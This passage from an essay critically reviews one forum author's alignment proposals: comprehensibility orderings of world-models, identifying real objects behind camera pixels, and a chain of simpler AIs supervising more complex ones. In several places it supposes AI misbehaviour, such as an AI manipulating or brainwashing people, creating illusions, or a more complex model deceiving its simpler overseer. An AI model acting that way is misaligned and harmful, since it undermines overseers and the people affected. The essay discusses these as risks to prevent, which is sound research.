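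Counting the taste machinery as comprehension also fits poorly with what Q Home writes about understanding in the later version of the profile. There Q Home imagines giving a person who knows no calculus a black box that solves calculus problems. Even with the box wired into their brain, the person doesn't understand calculus, because the box remains opaque to the rest of their mind. The machinery of taste is opaque in the same way. Q Home could say that "understanding" requires more than "comprehension" does, but would then need to state clearly what the principle means by comprehension.

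Q Home also gives conflicting accounts of what kind of claim the principle is. In the post, Q Home calls it empirical, in the sense that it is false of some possible value systems, but also "a priori true for humans", however wrong our beliefs about the world are. In the comments, Q Home says it "logically can't be false". One can partly reconcile these statements by saying that the principle follows for any creature of a certain kind, and that humans are of that kind. But Q Home has to learn what kind of creatures humans are from introspection and history, and both could mislead.

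Charlie Steiner pointed out that technology changes what is easy to optimize. Q Home replied that if technology had deeply changed which things are easy to comprehend, and people had used it to pursue most of their fundamental values, we would see life before technology as lacking most of what matters. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a historical fact about people that could have been otherwise. In the third step, Q Home claims only that hard things are "unlikely" to be current values, which is also weaker than a logical truth.

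### Protecting values without learning them

Q Home repeatedly told critics that the goal was a safe task-directed AGI, and contrasted it with a "Sovereign", an AGI that pursues long-term goals on its own. People could instruct the task-directed AGI to protect them from being killed, brainwashed or disempowered, and it would not do these things itself before they gave that instruction. It would not have to learn the whole of human ethics or build a utopia.

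This clarification matched Q Home's earlier position. The post already limits its proposal to task-directed AGI in the opening, and its argument is about "current" human values. Q Home had also made a similar suggestion to Abram Demski in 2022.

The narrower goal makes some of the objections less serious. An AGI that has to cure a disease without killing or manipulating anyone doesn't need to know which films are good, or what people will want after centuries of improving their minds. Q Home told Davidmanheim that the AGI "merely" has to avoid affecting human values in large and unintended ways.

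But the AGI still has to recognize such effects. If some of what people value in friendship lies outside the box Q Home wants to draw, an AGI could damage it without changing anything inside the box. Brainwashing raises the same problem, because an AGI that thinks in new ways might influence people by means they have no concept of. Q Home suggested that a set of simple concepts could be enough to prevent brainwashing even without a nuanced definition of it, but acknowledged that proving this would require fully formalizing the idea.

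## Missing formal definitions and the link to trained AI systems

"Half-baked idea", posted almost three months before the April 2025 post, sketched a procedure for giving an AI environmental goals. Q Home warned at the top that it was informal and had a lot of gaps, and worried that they might have missed something obvious that made the whole argument meaningless. LessWrong's feedback team had tried to find someone knowledgeable to look at it, without success, so Q Home asked readers for the biggest conceptual problems.

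### The animals and the camera

An AI watches a room full of animals through a camera, and its designers want it to care about the animals, not their images. Q Home starts from what is visible in the video, where the animals move continuously, at certain relative speeds, and have certain sizes. The designers give the AI a list of these "P properties", and the AI searches for a world-model containing objects that have them. Ideally it finds the clouds of atoms that move as the animals do. But it might settle on a model of the camera's screen, where patches of pixels move in the same way, and end up caring about pixels.

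Q Home's remedy is to make the AI search for the world-model with the most objects that have P properties. Many such objects never appear on camera, so a model of the screen alone should contain fewer of them than a model of the world. But a model could also raise its count by inventing objects. Q Home therefore wants to limit the model's complexity and suggests measuring something like the density of these objects in a relevant situation instead of their total number, but gives no formula for the limit or the density.

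A toy example shows what the search should find. Everything in a video game is made of small coloured balls, which keep swapping places at random. The player wants to push boxes to a certain spot. An AI could describe this game in terms of the picture on the screen, structures made of balls, single balls, or particles of light. Q Home thinks the AI should be able to work out that the player cares about the structures, because they are the easiest to control through ordinary play. This answer is sensible, but Q Home does not show how the search would reach it.

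One commenter recommended a paper on AI systems whose goals refer to a learned model of the world. Q Home quoted a passage whose author assumes a way of matching a description of a person to something in the model, and asked whether this ignored the main problem. The passage does leave out the matching step, which Q Home was trying to supply.

Another commenter made three objections:

- People would have to do too much of the work. The P properties alone would determine which outcomes the AI treats as good, whereas the commenter wanted the environment to do far more of the selecting.
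- The properties might fit the wrong things, such as atoms, quantum fields or a person's cells. The commenter doubted that an AI could learn to assign them as people would like without communicating with people.
- The scheme would be hard to integrate with modern machine learning. The commenter didn't mind research that assumes a tidy formal world-model, but found demonstrations in gridworlds (toy environments made of squares) unconvincing, because they often let researchers cheat on the other two problems.

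Q Home replied that the method is about environmental goals, not morals. It assumes that the AI ends up with an easily interpretable model, in which designers can tell real strawberries from pictures of strawberries and point the AI at the real ones. This partly answers the first objection, since the list no longer has to define what is good. But the search is supposed to produce an interpretable model, so Q Home can't assume one.

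The commenter illustrated the second objection with a joke about what atoms want and believe, and Q Home answered that the idea was not about modelling desires and beliefs. This answer does not solve the problem of cells, which also move continuously. The post contains a better answer, because the P properties include sizes and speeds, and people cannot easily steer a single cell by ordinary activity. Q Home also disagreed that the AI would need so much communication with people, arguing that real diamonds are easy to find among the things people can easily interact with. Q Home did not address machine learning in any of the replies.

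### From a list of properties to an ordering

In the April post, Q Home replaces the single list with a scale. Designers start with variables that describe human sensory data and choose the properties that make them easy to comprehend. A green ball, for instance, is easier to follow if it moves continuously and smoothly, changes slowly compared with other things in view, and does not have countless parts. To get the comprehensibility ordering, the designers then sort all other variables, including those nobody observes directly, into classes from V1 to Vn by how well they fit these properties.

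Q Home orders actions separately, from A1 to An. A variable counts as easy to optimize if changes in it are correlated with changes in a simple action. Q Home calls this definition incomplete, and it lacks, among other things, a test of causation. For example, it would count the wetness of streets as easy to optimize because it is correlated with opening umbrellas, a simple action, even though opening an umbrella doesn't make a street wet.

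The AI first builds a world-model from V1 variables alone, then a more predictive one from V2 variables, and so on. Q Home expects each model to be easy to interpret, so people could find diamonds in one of them and direct the AI to care about diamonds. Anything beyond Vn is "noise". The AI has to predict it, but its inner workings don't matter to people.

Q Home's own comparisons leave much for a formal definition to settle. Q Home considers a chair easier to comprehend than a fly, partly because it is bigger, but also easier than the Empire State Building, which is too big. A train is faster than a dog and too large to handle, but it runs on a track and has no brain, so Q Home ranks it as harder in some respects and easier in others. Putting trains and dogs on one scale requires deciding how much speed counts against predictability. Q Home acknowledges that reducing many dimensions to one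 involves arbitrary choices and loses information, but argues that human comprehension doesn't seem to have very many relevant dimensions.

The ordering is also supposed to prevent harmful side effects. Suppose someone tells an AI to make all cars pink. The AI is allowed to use paint, because spots of paint are fairly easy to comprehend and optimize, but it isn't allowed to create a rainbow-like illusion by steering individual water droplets in the air, because single droplets are much harder. Likewise, a pink car may change someone's state of mind because they notice it, but not through subliminal effects. The rule is meant to exclude illusions and manipulation just by comparing positions in the ordering, so a mistake in the ordering could allow them.

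### Paint, droplets and the choice of language

Charlie Steiner thought such mistakes were likely, because how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. Q Home assumes that humans and the AI share a scale of simplicity. If their scales differ, the AI might do something that is simple on its own scale but complicated on the human one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the order can flip. Language A has a short word for "paint" but has to describe each group of droplets separately. Language B has short commands for moving droplets but has to describe paint as a mixture of pigment, binder and solvent.

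| Plan | Length in language A | Length in language B |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the cars | 30 bits | 90 bits |
| Create the illusion with droplets | 200 bits | 60 bits |

An AI that prefers shorter plans chooses paint if it thinks in A and the illusion if it thinks in B. Such disagreements are limited, because adding a translation program turns any description in B into one in A. A plan can therefore be longer in A than in B by at most the length of that program. But the illusion takes 200 bits in A and 60 in B, so the program must be at least 140 bits long, and a difference of that size is enough to reverse the ranking.

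Q Home judges simplicity by smooth movement rather than program length, but both depend on the description. If an AI numbers the squares of a floor plan at random, a ball rolling across the floor appears to jump from square 17 to square 902. Q Home's April post quotes a similar worry from the results of a competition on how to get an AI to report what it knows. The organizers pointed out that the properties one might use to enforce continuity can change abruptly when the underlying state changes only a little. Q Home answers that the comprehension principle could be used to prove, though the post doesn't do so, that this won't happen unless something really weird is going on, in which case the AI should alert people.

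In reply to Steiner, Q Home wrote that there are many somewhat different scales, but humans and the AI share all of them, so designers can choose any one. They would start with properties that people definitely find easy and gradually relax them. Q Home expects these properties to capture everything important to human values long before they describe things that even the best mathematicians and physicists can't understand. This explains how designers might choose a scale, but not how they would make the AI think in terms of it, and Steiner's objection was about the AI's internal representation.

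Steiner applied the point about technology to pink paint, which seems simple because people can buy it. Making it from nothing requires a long supply chain, and an AI starting without any technology could probably learn to hack humans sooner. If availability counts towards ease, the AI will switch from paint to holograms or to manipulating people once those become readily available.

Q Home's answer separates how hard a technology is to comprehend from the resources it takes. If making paint is easier to comprehend than hacking humans but takes more resources, people can allow the AI those resources. If making paint is equally hard to comprehend, the AI should either not make it or keep the complicated part almost completely screened off from people. And if people have invented something that affects them in complicated ways, such as drugs, the AI does not need to build similar things. This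 answers the worry about cheap holograms well, because a lower price would not move them down the scale. But the AI still has to judge when a process is screened off well enough, which Q Home does not define.

Steiner warned that when a measure is fuzzy, it is easy to conclude that it favours whatever people want. Q Home agreed that it was "too early to buy" the story that the idea logically can't fail, or that all its flaws should be easy to predict and fix, but thought the idea original and probable enough to deserve attention. Without a definition of the scale, nobody can yet look for the idea's flaws systematically.

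### A mathematical tool and its limit

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that the idea Q Home was looking for already existed, as the Kolmogorov structure function. It measures how well the best model of a given complexity accounts for some data:

h_x(a) = min { log |S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ a }

- x is the data, written as a finite string of zeros and ones. It could be a video file.
- S is a finite set of strings that includes x. It serves as a model by saying that the data is one of these strings.
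- |S| is the number of strings in S, and log |S|, with the logarithm in base 2, is the number of bits needed to pick out x from among them.
- K(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of S, the length in bits of the shortest program that lists its members and stops.
- a is the largest complexity the model may have.
- h_x(a) is therefore the smallest number of bits still needed to identify x after choosing the best model within that limit.

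Suppose a string consists of 500 zeros followed by the results of 500 coin tosses. The very simple model "all strings of 1,000 bits" leaves 1,000 bits to specify. The slightly more complex model "all strings of 1,000 bits that begin with 500 zeros" leaves only 500. Any further complexity only writes coin tosses into the model, so each extra bit of model saves about one bit of remaining description. The sharp drop from 1,000 bits to 500 shows where the model has captured a real pattern.

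This resembles Q Home's sequence of world-models, in which each model is more complex than the last and predicts more. Q Home said the proposal needed a measure of complexity for different classes of models and a natural way to connect models so that people can identify the same object, such as a diamond, in both. Q Home thought the structure function looked promising for the measure, but not obviously for the connection.

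Gietelink Oldenziel thought the framework could also supply the connection. It describes data with a two-part code, where one part specifies a set and the other identifies the data within that set. Two codes can specify different sets that contain the same string, which gives two models of the same data.

After questioning Google's chatbot Gemini about this, Q Home objected that the framework doesn't locate objects inside a model. Suppose the data is a very long video of dogs. One program that generates a set of such videos might be a model of atomic physics, in which a dog is a stable cloud of atoms. The structure function measures how complex the set is and how far it narrows down the video, but it doesn't identify which atoms make up the dog.

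The definition supports Q Home here because it refers only to the set S and its complexity. If one program works with dogs and another with atoms but both list the same videos, they count as the same model under the function. Even if two codes both fit the video, that doesn't show which part of one corresponds to which part of the other.

Q Home's alternative is to restrict the internal structure of programs. A simple program can describe the statistical pattern of dog-shaped pixels. Q Home claims that either another program with a very similar internal structure describes the valuable physical objects causing those pixels, or no such objects exist. With programs of this kind, finding the dog should be trivial. Q Home notes that the claim is not obvious and depends on an analysis of human values. The claim also needs a precise definition of "very similar internal structure". Q Home asked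 Gemini several times for research on models that resemble the data they describe, and the only interesting reference it found was to agent-based models, which simulate many objects that each follow rules.

### A language for safe AI

Restricting the internal structure of programs amounts to making the AI think in a special language, and TsviBT questioned whether anyone could do this. Q Home wants to forbid the AI from achieving its goals through certain concepts. TsviBT thought it would be hard to tell which concepts an AI is really using, and mentioned a "conceptual Doppelgänger problem", in which a forbidden concept presumably returns in another form. Telling which concepts the AI is using is even harder if the people imposing the ban can't use the forbidden concepts themselves.

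Q Home replied that the April post mostly assumes an AI that generates its concepts in a language in which people can measure their complexity. An AI that can't think in arbitrary languages is supposed to be unable to create a harmful double of a forbidden concept. Q Home also confirmed TsviBT's summary of the supervision plan, in which people check a simple AI, A0, that thinks only about familiar things. Each AI then oversees a slightly more complex one, up to An, a general intelligence that can know things humans don't.

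TsviBT suspected a shell game that keeps moving the hard part out of sight. An AI that thinks only in the special language has to be both useful and safe, and TsviBT called achieving both "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem". Q Home agreed that defining such a language more or less restates the problem, but said the post also describes the language's core principle, the measure of comprehension and optimization, and argues that this principle should be enough for a big part of alignment.

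To show how a simple AI could judge a more complex one, Q Home used the task of protecting a diamond:

1. The simpler AI treats the diamond as a basic object, while the more complex AI models the world as clouds of atoms.
2. The comprehension principle makes it possible to find automatically which cloud of atoms corresponds to the diamond.
3. People can then tell which of the complex AI's plans would preserve the diamond, and whether any strange treatment of it is necessary.

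Q Home admits that checking necessity is probably hard and might take another new insight, and that finding the right cloud is, on its own, just the ontology identification problem again. Q Home offers the measure as the solution, but the measure has no exact definition yet, so the example shows only what a solution would make possible. The dog in the atomic model raises the same difficulty.

In another comment to TsviBT, Q Home listed what a complete version would have to prove. Besides the protection against killing and brainwashing, it would also have to show that a more complicated model cannot deceive a simpler one and that the most complicated model has at least human-level intelligence. Q Home considered the idea more specific than many others in alignment. The list makes it clearer what would count as success, but it also makes the safety of the whole chain depend on theorems nobody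 has proved.

### Neural networks

Training a neural network adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent. To use the ordering on such a system, someone would have to translate its internal workings into V variables or find a way to train it to use them. One proposal in the April post compares a chain of ever simpler AIs to clones of Einstein with ever simpler brains. It works only if translating those "brains" into models made of V variables takes few resources. Q Home lists this as an assumption but doesn't say how to do the translation.

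The objection about machine learning goes back to 2022. In *Can you force a neural network to keep generalizing?* (Q Home, 2022), Q Home asked how a network could learn broader concepts. The example was a network that told cars from poodles by looking for wheels. Q Home thought a picture of a poodle on wheels would force it to relearn everything. Q Home wanted the network instead to broaden "wheel" to "anything like a circle", which also covers round tufts of fur, and then learn that a car's circles are separate while a poodle's are joined together. It would then still be able to classify the poodle on wheels.

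Q Home also suggested using DeepDream, a technique that runs an image-recognition network in reverse so that pictures take on the features it has learned to detect. The network would make cars look more like dogs and dogs more like cars, then train on both the original and altered pictures, and repeat the process.

One commenter said Q Home's account of ordinary training was wrong, because networks learn what a wheel is and that cars have wheels more or less smoothly in parallel, not one after the other. They recommended programming a few training algorithms from scratch. They also found the description too vague to turn into useful mathematics, and where they could see a way to do so, the result seemed false. They did not think the idea was fundamentally bad, and pointed out that in machine learning someone has often tried an idea before, but poorly, so a precise version can still improve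 on it.

Q Home called the point about training a nitpick that probably didn't affect the idea. This is partly fair, since broadening features might help a network however it learned them. But Q Home had presented the method as a contrast with ordinary training, and misunderstanding training makes it hard to know what the method would change. In the comments on *Can you force a neural network to keep generalizing*, Q Home doubted that vagueness was a meaningful concept and argued that people should be able to discuss learning without mathematics. People can discuss it that way, but training a network requires an exact rule for adjusting its weights, and Q Home had not given one for broadening a wheel into a circle.

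By 2025, Q Home admitted the gap more readily. Near the end of the exchange with TristanTrim, Q Home wrote, "I don't know how to apply my idea directly to neural networks." In the comments on "Half-baked idea", Q Home claimed to be "almost mathematically illiterate" apart from knowing many concepts from popular materials. The later version of the profile describes the work as philosophical and conceptual research by someone with "no mathematical or programming skills". Someone else would probably have to write the definitions and test them on a trained system, and no commenter on either post took this on.
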